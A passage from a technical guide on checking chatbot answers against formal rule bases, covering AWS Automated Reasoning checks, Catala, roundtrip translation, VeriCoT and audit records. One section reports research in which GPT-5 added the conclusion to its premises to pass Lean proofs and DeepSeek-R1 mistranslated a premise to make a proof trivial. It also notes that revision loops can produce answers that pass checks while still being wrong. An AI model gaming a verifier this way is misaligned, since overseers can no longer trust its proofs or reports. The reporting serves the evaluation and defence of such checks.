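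A program then searches the combined rules for contradictions, variables that no rule uses, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest. Such a group may mean that a connecting rule is missing. People could not do this by eye on a large document. From 274 pages of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), the creator produced 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which can form more than a million pairs. An and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the rule base grows smoothly with the length of the text, but they do not report how many of the rules were faithful to it. An expert who spent five minutes checking each rule would need about 120 hours.

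Test cases let people find errors without reading every rule. People can write a question, an answer and the verdict they expect, and AWS can also generate such questions from the policy, according to its announcement *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). When one of these tests fails, either the rules are wrong or the language model has mistranslated the question. To find out which, a person can review situations that the solver generates directly from the rules, such as a part-time employee with three years' service who is eligible for leave, and mark whether each should be possible. No language model interprets these situations, so a wrong result must come from the rules. The most useful cases lie on the boundaries, such as an employee with exactly 12 months' service, which would expose the slip in AWS's guide.

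Finally, a domain expert reviews the draft. The expert may not read logic, so AWS also shows the rules in structured English, which it produces from fixed templates because a language model's paraphrase might hide an error. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a fidelity report, which breaks the source document into single statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. Missing links show the expert which statements may have been omitted and which rules may have been invented. The report also scores the rules for accuracy from 0 to 1, but the scoring is automatic, so a high score does not replace the expert's review.

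### General rules with exceptions

Policies and statutes usually begin with a general rule and list the exceptions later, sometimes pages later. A tool that formalizes one passage at a time easily misses the connection. An and colleagues met this problem when they formalized the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The draft included these two rules:

- General rule: if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger gets no refund.
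- Boarding rule: if the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger gets a refund.

In one case, an airline denied a passenger boarding and the flight left without her. The general rule allows no refund when the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, but the boarding rule grants her one. The two rules cannot both hold given these facts, so the engine returned "impossible" and named both rules.

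An engine that searched only for a proof would miss the conflict, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Testing whether the rules can all hold together would miss it too, because these two can, as long as the airline never denies anyone boarding on a flight that then departs. The conflict appears only when somebody tests a case like hers.

The builder fixes this by ranking the boarding rule above the general rule. The engine first finds the rules whose conditions hold, then sets aside any of those that conflict with a higher-ranked one in the same group. Both rules' conditions hold for this passenger, so the engine sets aside the general rule and she gets her refund. For a passenger who overslept, only the general rule's conditions hold, so he gets no refund.

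AWS's notation has no priorities, because all its rules apply at once. The builder has to write the exception into the general rule instead:

`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel) (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING))) (not isRefundEligible))`

Ryanair's policy lists several special circumstances, and each would lengthen this rule. A builder can collect them in one variable, such as `hasSpecialCircumstance`, but must then define it as true if one of the listed circumstances applies and false otherwise. Without the "false otherwise" condition, the engine cannot rule out an unlisted circumstance for the passenger who overslept, and his case becomes undetermined.

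The two repairs also differ when a fact is missing.

| Why the passenger did not travel | With an order of priority | With the exception in the general rule |
|---|---|---|
| the airline denied boarding | refund | refund |
| the passenger overslept | no refund | no refund |
| unknown | no refund | undetermined |

When rules are ranked by priority, the general rule applies until someone establishes an exception. This suits a tax office that puts the burden of proof on the taxpayer, but it is dangerous when checking drugs against allergies because the system, like Prolog, treats an unrecorded allergy as no allergy.

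### Catala, a language for statutes

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a language designed for law, with priorities built in. Its main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which generally lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph replaces $250,000 with $500,000 for married couples who file jointly, if one spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has used the exclusion in the past two years.

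Suppose such a couple sells at a gain of $400,000. The general limit would leave $150,000 of it counted as income, but the exception excludes the full amount. A conventional programmer would test for the couple first and then fall back on the general limit, which reverses the order of the statute and makes it hard for a lawyer to compare the code with the law. In Catala, the code follows the statute paragraph by paragraph, and the programmer marks the later paragraph as an exception to the earlier one. Catala is based on prioritized default logic, which applies a rule when its condition holds and no exception to it applies. If two exceptions apply and neither outranks the other, the program stops with an error, and someone has to recheck the law.

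Writing a statute in Catala also exposes choices that are easy to miss in the prose. Catala counts periods in days, so the programmer has to decide how many days are in "two years" when one of them is a leap year. Another paragraph of the statute gives a surviving spouse the higher limit if the couple met the conditions immediately before the death, so the program has to evaluate the same conditions as of an earlier date.

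Merigoux and colleagues tried Catala on Section 121 and on French family benefits, and found a bug in the official implementation of the benefits while formalizing them. Lawyers helped design the notation and preferred long keywords to the compact symbols that programmers like. The team also produced a computer-checked proof that the core steps of converting Catala into executable code are correct. The proof does not cover the translation of the law into Catala. Merigoux (2022) observes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the programmer is responsible for making sure a program captures the letter and intent of the law.

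Merigoux and colleagues illustrate the need for tools like Catala with French military pay, which involves 174 bonuses and supplements. France tried three times to modernize the software, and some military spouses received a paycheck of three cents. Government use of Catala is still at an early stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with the national family-benefits fund and one with the tax administration. These show that officials take the approach seriously, but not yet how it performs over years of paying real benefits.

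### What vetting achieved for one airline

With Catala, lawyers and programmers write the rules together, whereas AWS has a machine write a draft and people correct it. The Ryanair study gives some idea of how much the correction matters, because An and colleagues compared the machine's draft with a version that people had revised over several person-hours. Their 62 tests came in roughly equal parts from the policy's own sentences, a language model, and three people who wrote questions and answers. They classed the answers by hand, 44 as correct and 18 as wrong or incomplete.

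| | Draft alone | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the system approved | 11 of 44 (25%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
| Other answers that the system approved | 2 of 18 (11%) | 0 of 18 |

The verdicts guided the revision. An "impossible" verdict consistently pointed to a conflict between rules, often because the draft had missed an exception. When the language models translated an answer in different ways, or could not translate it at all, a variable was usually missing or badly described. Only a person could settle some of the problems. For example, the policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who waited and then flew can claim it.

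The improvement in approving correct answers is fairly convincing, although more than half of them still failed to get through. The fall in false approvals, meaning wrong answers that the check lets through, is much less certain. If the true rate of false approval is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in 18 tests is

(1 − *p*)^18.

A clean result would still occur 5% of the time if the true rate *p* were about 15%, so the result is compatible with a rate higher than the 11% observed before vetting. If vetting had left the true rate at 11%, a clean result would still have occurred about 12% of the time.

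The evidence is also weaker because the team ran some of the tests during the revision and held back only about a third. If that third included six of the 18 wrong answers, the unseen tests alone are compatible with a false-approval rate as high as 39%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 wrong answers that the vetters had never seen, with none getting through. Collecting them is tedious but not difficult, and a company that relies on the check for refunds or payments should do it.

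### Translating back and forth

Expert reading is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to flag suspicious rules automatically. One method is to translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English, translate that English into logic again, and compare the two formal versions. A solver can compare them exactly by searching for a situation in which one version holds and the other does not. If none exists, the versions are equivalent.

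Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. They gave the models a fixed vocabulary for each code so that differences in wording would not be mistaken for differences in meaning. When the two versions disagreed, a language model judged which of the three translations was wrong. The system then repaired that translation and tried again, up to three times.

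| Rules | Language model | Versions agree at first | Versions agree after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 judged its own errors poorly. It attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of the traffic rounds and 97% of the wildlife rounds, mostly because its instructions told it to examine that one first. When Claude did the judging and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

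Agreement does not prove that a rule is faithful to the original text. Suppose the first translation of the parental-leave rule omits "full-time". An accurate translation back into English gives leave to all employees with 12 months' service, and an accurate translation of that sentence into logic reproduces the faulty rule, so the two versions agree although both are wrong. If the second and third translations were always perfect, every first translation would pass, even an unfaithful one, because the solver does not check the rule against the original text.

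The rise after repair also looks better than it is. Claude placed the fault in the third translation in 55% of the traffic rounds and 60% of the wildlife rounds. That translation is used only for comparison, so repairing it doesn't change the rule a company would install.

Agreement is still informative, probably because a model that mistranslates a rule once tends to mistranslate it again. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, smaller language model to compare each original rule with its translation back into English. Before any repair, this model judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules whose formal versions agreed and 24% of those whose versions disagreed. One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the solver's verdict. Of these, 13 of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed, and the other four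 had minor faults. Most alarms in this small sample were therefore false, and the check is more useful for choosing which rules an expert should read first than for choosing which ones nobody needs to read.

Repair failed for some rules because the vocabulary lacked a concept they needed, or because they nested "and" and "or", set a numerical limit that depended on something else, or contained an exception. The English version tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation then reversed its meaning. Amrollahi and colleagues also formalized each rule separately, so their method would not have revealed Ryanair's conflict between a general rule and an exception elsewhere in the document.

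### Whether models bend a formalization to get a result

A language model that drafts rules may write unfaithful ones if that is the easiest way to produce a proof or pass a test. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behavior in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem gave premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate them into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and prove or refute the conclusion. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model could pass the check by adding the conclusion to the premises.

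When a model did the whole job in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating, and between 94% and 98% of the definite answers were right. They also told the models to prove a particular answer, whether or not it was correct, and in one version hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure when the answer did not follow. The hint may have had some effect, since 17 of 49 wrong results relied on unfaithful translations with it, compared with 12 of 75 without it. But the numbers are small, and another language model did the classifying.

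The results changed when the models had to translate first and then write a proof without altering the translation. In about 900 such runs, GPT-5 added premises 107 times. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, it had added the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the fixed translation, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise established that the last summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, but DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about those games, which made the proof trivial.

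A company should lock its rules once people have approved them, because comparing the files before and after will reveal any added premise. Locking won't catch a mistranslation in the original draft. In the Olympic example, the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed the problem.

Automatic repair of a rule base creates a similar incentive. In June 2026, AWS introduced a workflow in which the customer supplies tests and the system works out which rule changes would make the tests pass. A new rule that merely restates one test's expected answer would pass that test but might do harm elsewhere. Customers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the workflow and reading every rule it changes.

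Stronger models cannot yet replace that reading. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave eight models 460 mathematical statements with their formal versions and asked them to mark which phrases corresponded and where the meaning differed. GPT-6 Astra was best at finding defects, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the faulty items, and in only 4.5% of the items with two or more. When the researchers withheld the surrounding text that fixed a statement's meaning, the best model recognized only 28.2% of the undecidable cases as undecidable and often gave a firm verdict on the others. The test was strict, because a model had to locate each fault and not just suspect one, and results from mathematics may not carry over to law. But a company handbook also depends on context that is not on the page. Experts miss faults too, and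 one faulty formalization in the study came from a collection that specialists had already curated, which is a good reason to have a second person read important rules.

### Keeping the rule base current

Rules change, and a case does not always fall under the latest version. Suppose a company lowers its limit for small expense claims from $500 to $100 on 1 July. An employee buys a $300 train ticket on 28 June, files the claim on 5 July, and the company decides it on 10 July. Whether the old limit applies depends on which of the three dates counts. The new policy should specify this, and if it does not, someone has to decide. Each rule therefore needs a start date and, once it is replaced, an end date. The engine also needs the relevant date as one of the facts of the case.

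The software needs versions of its own. AWS keeps an editable draft and numbered versions that nobody can change. A live check can refer to a numbered version, so work on the draft does not affect it. After an amendment, the team should run all the old tests again and generate a new fidelity report. Some tests will fail because the correct answer has changed, and the team has to update those one by one.

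A solver can help here too, using the same kind of comparison as Amrollahi and colleagues. Given the old and new rules, it can search for a case where their results differ. If the company meant to change only the treatment of claims between $100 and $500, any difference for a $50 claim is a mistake. This check is particularly useful when a language model has redrafted a whole section to incorporate one amended sentence.

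The hardest part of upkeep is deciding who may interpret an unclear text. When a language model formalizes Ryanair's sentence about five-hour delays, it has to choose whether passengers who flew can claim, and may do so without alerting anyone. That choice, like the choice of a number to replace a vague term, belongs to someone with authority over the policy, such as the head of customer service or the company's lawyers, not to the engineer who notices the problem. The team should store the question, the chosen reading, the person's name and the date with the rule, so that the next editor doesn't mistake the choice for something the text states. If the company controls the original document, it should then correct the sentence there too, so that customers and staff read the same rule that the engine applies.

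## Translating a case and running the check

Experts can spend weeks on a rule base, but nobody can review the translation of every case. A company's chatbot may answer thousands of questions a day, and a language model has to translate each question and answer into the engine's notation within seconds. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks are an attempt to make this translation reliable, and An and colleagues have published both the algorithm and a test of it.

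### Premises, conclusions and agreement

The check treats a reply as an "if … then" statement. The premises, *P*, are the facts that the question and the reply take for granted, and the conclusion, *C*, is what the reply asserts. Suppose an employee writes that she has worked full-time for two years and asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. The translation is

- *P*: `(and isFullTime (= tenureMonths 24))`
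- *C*: `eligibleForParentalLeave`

A longer reply produces several such pairs, and the engine checks each one separately. It treats the premises as true. If the employee has actually worked there for only six months, the reply can still pass, because her eligibility follows from what she wrote. A company that wants to catch the error has to look up her start date in its own records.

To catch mistranslations, the system has three language models translate the same text and uses a solver to compare the results. Each pair gets a confidence score, which is the share of the *k* translations that support it:

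confidence(*P*, *C*) = (number of translations that entail "if *P*, then *C*" without contradicting *P*) / *k*.

Suppose two models translate the reply correctly and the third translates "two years" as `tenureMonths = 2`. The third translation describes an employee with two months' service, so it entails nothing about an employee with 24 months' service. The correct pair scores 2/3, but the system requires 3/3 by default, so it reports that the translation is ambiguous and gives no verdict on the reply.

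The words "without contradicting *P*" are needed because "if *P*, then *C*" is automatically true when *P* cannot hold. If they were left out, a translation that described the employee as part-time would support every claim about her rights as a full-timer.

The translations do not have to match exactly. If the third model had left out only "full-time", its version would extend leave to everyone with 24 months' service. That broader statement entails the narrower one, so the correct pair would score 3/3. The broader pair would score 1/3, because the other two translations do not entail it. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* advises customers to act on the worst verdict among a reply's pairs, so the reply would still count as ambiguous.

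Comparing the three models' translations can't reveal a mistake they all make. If the rule base describes `tenureMonths` vaguely, all three may wrongly enter 2, and the pair will still get a perfect score. AWS calls variable descriptions the "single most important factor in translation accuracy".

### The seven verdicts

Once a pair passes the comparison, the solver tests it against the rule base, *M*. The system checks the conditions below in order and returns the verdict for the first one that holds.

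| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | the text or its translation exceeds a length limit | a reply that covers the whole benefits handbook |
| Translation ambiguous | the confidence score is below the threshold | one model reads "two years" as two months |
| No translations | the models cannot express the text in the rule base's variables | a question about the weather |
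| Impossible | *M* entails "not *P*" | an employee with minus five months' service |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* together entail "not *C*" | the reply grants leave to a part-timer, whom a rule excludes |
| Valid | *M* and *P* together entail *C* | the reply grants leave to a full-timer with 24 months' service |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* together entail neither *C* nor "not *C*" | the reply grants leave to someone who never mentioned her hours |

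AWS calls an undetermined result "satisfiable". The check has to test for "impossible" before "invalid" and "valid", because contradictory premises entail every conclusion and its opposite.

With each verdict, the system gives information to whoever has to act on it. For "valid", "invalid" and "impossible", it lists the rules that led to the verdict. For "satisfiable", it gives two scenarios that fit the rules, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. For an ambiguous translation, it shows two of the possible translations and a situation in which they differ.

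### A park ticket, worked through

An and colleagues illustrate the check with the admission policy of an imaginary park. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of their fee with credits, which the park sells in blocks of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final amount the visitor spends.

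A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot tells her she does not have enough money.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| Fee with the processing charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Price of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Cash for the rest of the fee | $32.50 | $23.125 |
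| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with 15 credits she can get in and have six cents left. No other number works. Ten would bring the total to about $37.54, and 20 would cover more than half of the fee.

An and colleagues also gave the question to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both approved the chatbot's answer. Each correctly calculated the total without credits as $35.75, but dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount, without calculating the total with them. Both models date from 2025, and a current one may well calculate both totals. The solver searches for any situation that fits the rules, so it doesn't need to judge which options look promising.

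The solver's verdict, "satisfiable", is too mild. The visitor asked whether she *can* visit, and she can, so the chatbot was wrong. But the rule base treats the number of credits as an unknown fact rather than her choice, so the solver finds one situation in which she gets in and another in which she does not. The verdict still stops the answer from passing as valid, but a builder should expect "satisfiable" on questions about what somebody can do when the true answer is a plain yes or no.

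### The main test

An and colleagues first released their study in November 2025. Its main test uses ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They took 377 correct answers and added 186 wrong ones, most of which they made by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. An answer that leaves out a necessary condition therefore counts as wrong. Fourteen of the wrong answers belong to questions that cannot be answered from the documents. The team ran all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. AWS's tool drafted the rule bases, and nobody corrected them.

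When all three translations had to agree, the check approved 169 of the 1,131 right answers (14.9%) and 10 of the 558 wrong ones (1.8%), so 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong.

The team compared the check with two kinds of alternative. A language-model judge reads the document, the question and the answer and gives a verdict directly. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, tests whether an answer is consistent with others that a model generates. The earlier hybrids LINC, Logic-LM and Proof of Thought use reasoning engines, but they formalize the source document again for every question, so nobody can vet the rules beforehand.

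| Method | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS check, all three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| AWS check, two of three agree | 2.5% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| AWS check, a single translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 5.4% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
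| SelfCheckGPT | 21.1% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| LINC | 0.2% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Logic-LM | 5.9% | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| Proof of Thought | 33.9% | 72.2% | 18.8% |

LINC approved only one wrong answer, but it failed to formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 runs. The AWS check failed in this way five times. Both translate the text several times, but LINC takes a vote on the solver's verdicts, whereas AWS compares the translations. Two different mistranslations can lead to the same verdict by chance, and a vote would count them as agreeing.

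Requiring three translations to agree reduced the AWS check's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also eliminated almost half of the correct ones. Some of the check's caution may also come from the drafted rules rather than the engine. In a separate run, when the team gave the three judges the drafted rules instead of the document, the judges' wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 and their correct ones from 304 to 259.

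The ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers, because each item ran three times. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. A chatbot might, for example, confuse two similar benefits, which is harder to spot than a reversed "yes". Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because the altered data is not public.

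AWS was also testing its own product, and its staff wrote the judges' instructions. Each judge had to look for any condition or exception the answer failed to mention, and to choose among AWS's own seven verdicts. A customer might write more lenient instructions and get a judge that approves far more answers, rightly or wrongly. The single judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of better models have come out since.

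### What "soundness" measures

AWS's headline result is that the check exceeds 99% "soundness". Logicians call a system sound if it never proves anything false. An and colleagues define the word differently:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all requests).

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%. A system that always abstains would score 100%.

A check can raise its soundness substantially just by approving fewer answers. The single judge with extended thinking scored 97.1%. If 73% of its approvals were discarded at random, it would approve 14.9% of right answers, the same as the AWS check, and 2.4% of wrong ones. Its soundness would then be 99.2%, above AWS's 99% target. Most of the AWS check's lead over this judge in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers, and only a small part comes from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

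Anyone choosing a check also needs to know at least its false-approval rate and its coverage. The false-approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the check lets through. Coverage is the share of all requests that it approves, which nobody then has to review. Both depend on the answers as well as the check, and a third of the answers in the test were wrong, a higher error rate than a decent chatbot's.

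Suppose an agent errs 5% of the time, so that 10,000 requests produce 500 wrong answers and 9,500 right ones. If the rates from the test carry over, the results are roughly these:

| Per 10,000 requests | AWS check, all three agree | One judge with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 9 | 44 |
| Right answers approved | 1,420 | 5,225 |
| Coverage | 14% | 53% |
| Answers left for a person | 8,571 | 4,731 |
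| Approvals that are wrong | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The AWS check lets through 35 fewer wrong answers than the judge but leaves 3,840 more answers for people to review, or about 110 extra reviews for each wrong answer it stops. It is the better choice if stopping one wrong answer is worth 110 extra reviews, as it might be when a bank's chatbot promises a customer an interest-free loan. The judge is better for questions about office parking, where an employee can correct a mistake the next day.

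A company with enough staff for 5,000 careful reviews cannot do 8,571 carefully, and tired reviewers may approve errors that the check had rightly held back. Assuming that the rates carry over also makes both methods look better than they are, because the few mistakes a good agent makes are probably subtler than a reversed claim.

An and colleagues defend their emphasis on soundness by pointing to their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of exchanges a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. The team concedes that the measure rewards abstention and reports the share of right answers approved alongside it. They also argue that a withheld answer is not a failure, because the system can revise it or pass it to a support agent. That is reasonable where revision works or an agent is available, but otherwise a customer may get nothing even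 though the withheld answer was correct.

A buyer could not have learned about this trade-off from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" without defining accuracy. In the published test, the check detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and 42.4% of all its verdicts were right, which is the usual measure of accuracy. Only soundness comes near 99%. Coverage improves with a vetted rule base. In the airline study, the check approved almost half of the correct answers after people had revised the rules.

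### Revising an answer until it passes

A system can also send a rejected answer back to the language model, along with the verdict and the rules or scenarios behind it, and check the new version. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, using rule bases that people had vetted. The share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, because the two scenarios show which condition is missing. In the park example, the chatbot could change its answer to "only if you buy 15 credits". Within five rounds, revision made 83% of the "invalid" answers and 69% of the "satisfiable" ones valid, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations. None of the "impossible" ones became valid, since a new answer cannot resolve a conflict in the question or the rule base.

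The 46% figure comes from the check itself, and An and colleagues do not report how many of the revised answers were correct. Revision also helped much less on the ConditionalQA data, where nobody had vetted the rules. The share of valid answers there rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. The three language-model judges rejected about two in five of the final answers that had passed the AWS check. The judges also reject many correct answers, so this share is not an error rate. But a model that rewrites its answer until it passes may settle on wording that passes even though the answer is wrong.

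The 14 unanswerable questions are a better test, because people had labelled them and no answer to them should pass. The AWS check approved an answer to one of them after up to ten rounds of revision. The three judges, with their own revision loop, approved answers to nine, and three more lenient methods based on language models each approved answers to all 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that repeated revision is less likely to get a bad answer past an engine than past a judge.

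AWS recommends stopping after two to five rounds and then showing a fallback message or the best version with a warning. It also suggests asking the user for missing facts. If an employee has not mentioned her hours, asking "Do you work full-time?" will help her more than a reply that lists every condition in the handbook.

### Running the check in an application

The three translations take time. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check, and each round of revision adds another delay. This hardly matters for an email that a clerk will send later, but it is a long wait in a live chat. A gate on structured payment requests avoids the delay because those requests need no translation.

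Smaller translation models could shorten the wait. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on translations by Claude Sonnet 3.7. The small model's median time was 4.0 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for Sonnet. On a set of logic problems, its first translation was logically equivalent to the reference version 44% of the time, up from 16% before training. Hou and colleagues compare the two models' speed but not their accuracy, so a buyer cannot tell how much accuracy they would lose by using the faster model.

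The service reports verdicts but does not block any replies, so the customer's own software must determine what happens to each one. AWS's documentation shows several ways a wrong answer can get through at this point.

The first is that the check may never run. Two of the three ways of calling the service require the programmer to mark the text to be checked. If the marks are missing, the request still succeeds, and the only sign that the check didn't run is a usage counter that reads zero. A program should test that counter on every request.

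A "valid" verdict also covers only the claims that the models translated. The service lists untranslated claims separately, and an application that ignores the list will present the whole reply as verified.

Replies that the models cannot translate at all need the most care. AWS treats them as off-topic and suggests showing them to the user unchecked. Its sample code for combining verdicts even ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid". That makes sense for a remark about the weather, but the same verdict appears when the rule base lacks a relevant variable. An and colleagues counted "no translations" as a rejection in their test, so a company that follows AWS's suggestion may let through more wrong answers than the test's 1.8%. In regulated work it is safer to treat the verdict as an abstention.

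### Whether agreement shows that a translation is right

The AWS check relies on the idea that translations which agree are probably correct. Hou and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They had their trained model translate each problem ten times and used a solver to group equivalent translations. The largest group was correct for 25.9% of the problems, compared with 24.1% for a translation chosen at random. For nearly all the problems that the model translated correctly at least once, the correct translation was in one of the two largest groups, but size alone was a poor guide to which one.

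This is a weak version of the idea, because ten attempts by one small model are likely to repeat the same mistake. AWS uses several models and requires them to be unanimous, which removed many wrong approvals in its own test. A company should still measure how often unanimous translations of its own documents are wrong, because a badly described variable will lead every model to a wrong translation.

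A translation can also be tested on concrete examples. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a language model invent two simple situations for each condition it has translated, one that the condition allows and one that it forbids. The solver then checks that the formal version allows the first and forbids the second.

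One of their examples comes from a law school admissions test. A repair shop handles radios, televisions and video recorders, and Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might wrongly translate this rule as "there is *some* type of machine that they do not both repair." The forbidden example, in which both repair televisions, exposes the mistake because the faulty version allows it if, say, they do not both repair radios.

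Using GPT-4, the method confirmed its translations for 21.7% of the 230 law school questions, and 94% of the confirmed answers matched the answer key. Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute the mismatches to errors in the key and put the corrected figure at 100%. On easier puzzles from the ProofWriter collection, the method confirmed its translations for 75.2%. Only about 50 law school answers were confirmed, so even if all of them were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. The same model writes both the translation and the examples, so if it misunderstands the condition, both may be wrong in the same way.

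### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

All these checks examine a finished answer or the translation of a problem. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, VeriCoT, that instead checks each step of the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. The system collects the rules it needs as it goes along, so no one has to prepare a rule base.

The VeriCoT paper uses the example of a benefits rule under which a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. VeriCoT translates each step of the reasoning into logic and tests whether it follows from what the system has already accepted. If it does not, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the document or common knowledge.

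| Step in the model's reasoning | What VeriCoT adds to support it |
|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same facts, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, from common knowledge |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, from the document |
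| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | nothing, because this follows from the earlier steps |

A step fails if it contradicts the accepted statements, if no suitable premise supports it, or if the system cannot translate it. The first two are easy to confuse. For example, the step "Charlie is at most 15" would fail for lack of support. Feng and colleagues write that it would contradict the premise about ages, but that premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and a child of 12 satisfies both statements. A contradiction would need another premise, that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one.

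Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on logic puzzles, US tax cases and biomedical questions.

| Test | All answers that were right | Reasoning that passed | Right answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Tax cases (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |

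A pass is strong evidence that an answer is correct on the puzzles, which state all their rules, but much weaker evidence on the other two tests. About 13% of the tax answers that passed were wrong, compared with 20% of all tax answers, and on the biomedical questions a pass made almost no difference to the error rate. A tax office or hospital therefore could not skip human review because an answer passed.

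One likely reason is that nobody has vetted the premises, and a language model can often find a plausible-sounding assumption to support a bad step. When another language model reviewed the common-knowledge premises for the tax cases, it found 84% acceptable. VeriCoT's list of premises may therefore be more useful than its verdict, because a tax adviser can read a few assumptions in plain English and reject any that are false. Even then, sound written reasoning does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

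Feng and colleagues also returned failed reasoning to the model with an explanation of the errors. The share that passed rose to 60.1% on the puzzles, 25.2% on the tax cases and 33.4% on the biomedical questions. The share of right answers changed little, falling by 1.7 percentage points on the puzzles and rising by 1.4 points on the tax cases and 0.6 points on the biomedical questions. The feedback mostly helped the model write arguments that the solver could verify, and seldom led it to correct a wrong answer.

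## Keeping a record that an auditor or regulator can use

Months after a system declines a claim, the claimant may appeal or an auditor may pick the case for review. The company then has to show how it reached the decision, so it needs an audit trail, a stored record that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened. A practical test is whether someone who has never worked at the company can reach the same decision from the record alone.

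### What an outsider needs to repeat a decision

The engine's trace starts from rules and facts that are already in formal notation, so an auditor or regulator also needs the documents they came from.

The language model's step is the hardest to repeat. A year later, the model may extract different facts from the same invoice, or the vendor may have withdrawn the model. So the record must contain the facts the model extracted, not just its instructions. It must also give each fact's location in the source, such as a page and line, so that a reviewer can check it quickly. If a fact came from a database, the record must include its value at the time of the decision, because the entry may have changed since.

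The record should also give the version of the rule base, the date that determined which version applied, and the version of the engine. The engine version matters because a newer one may run out of time on a case that an older one settled, or cite different rules for the same result.

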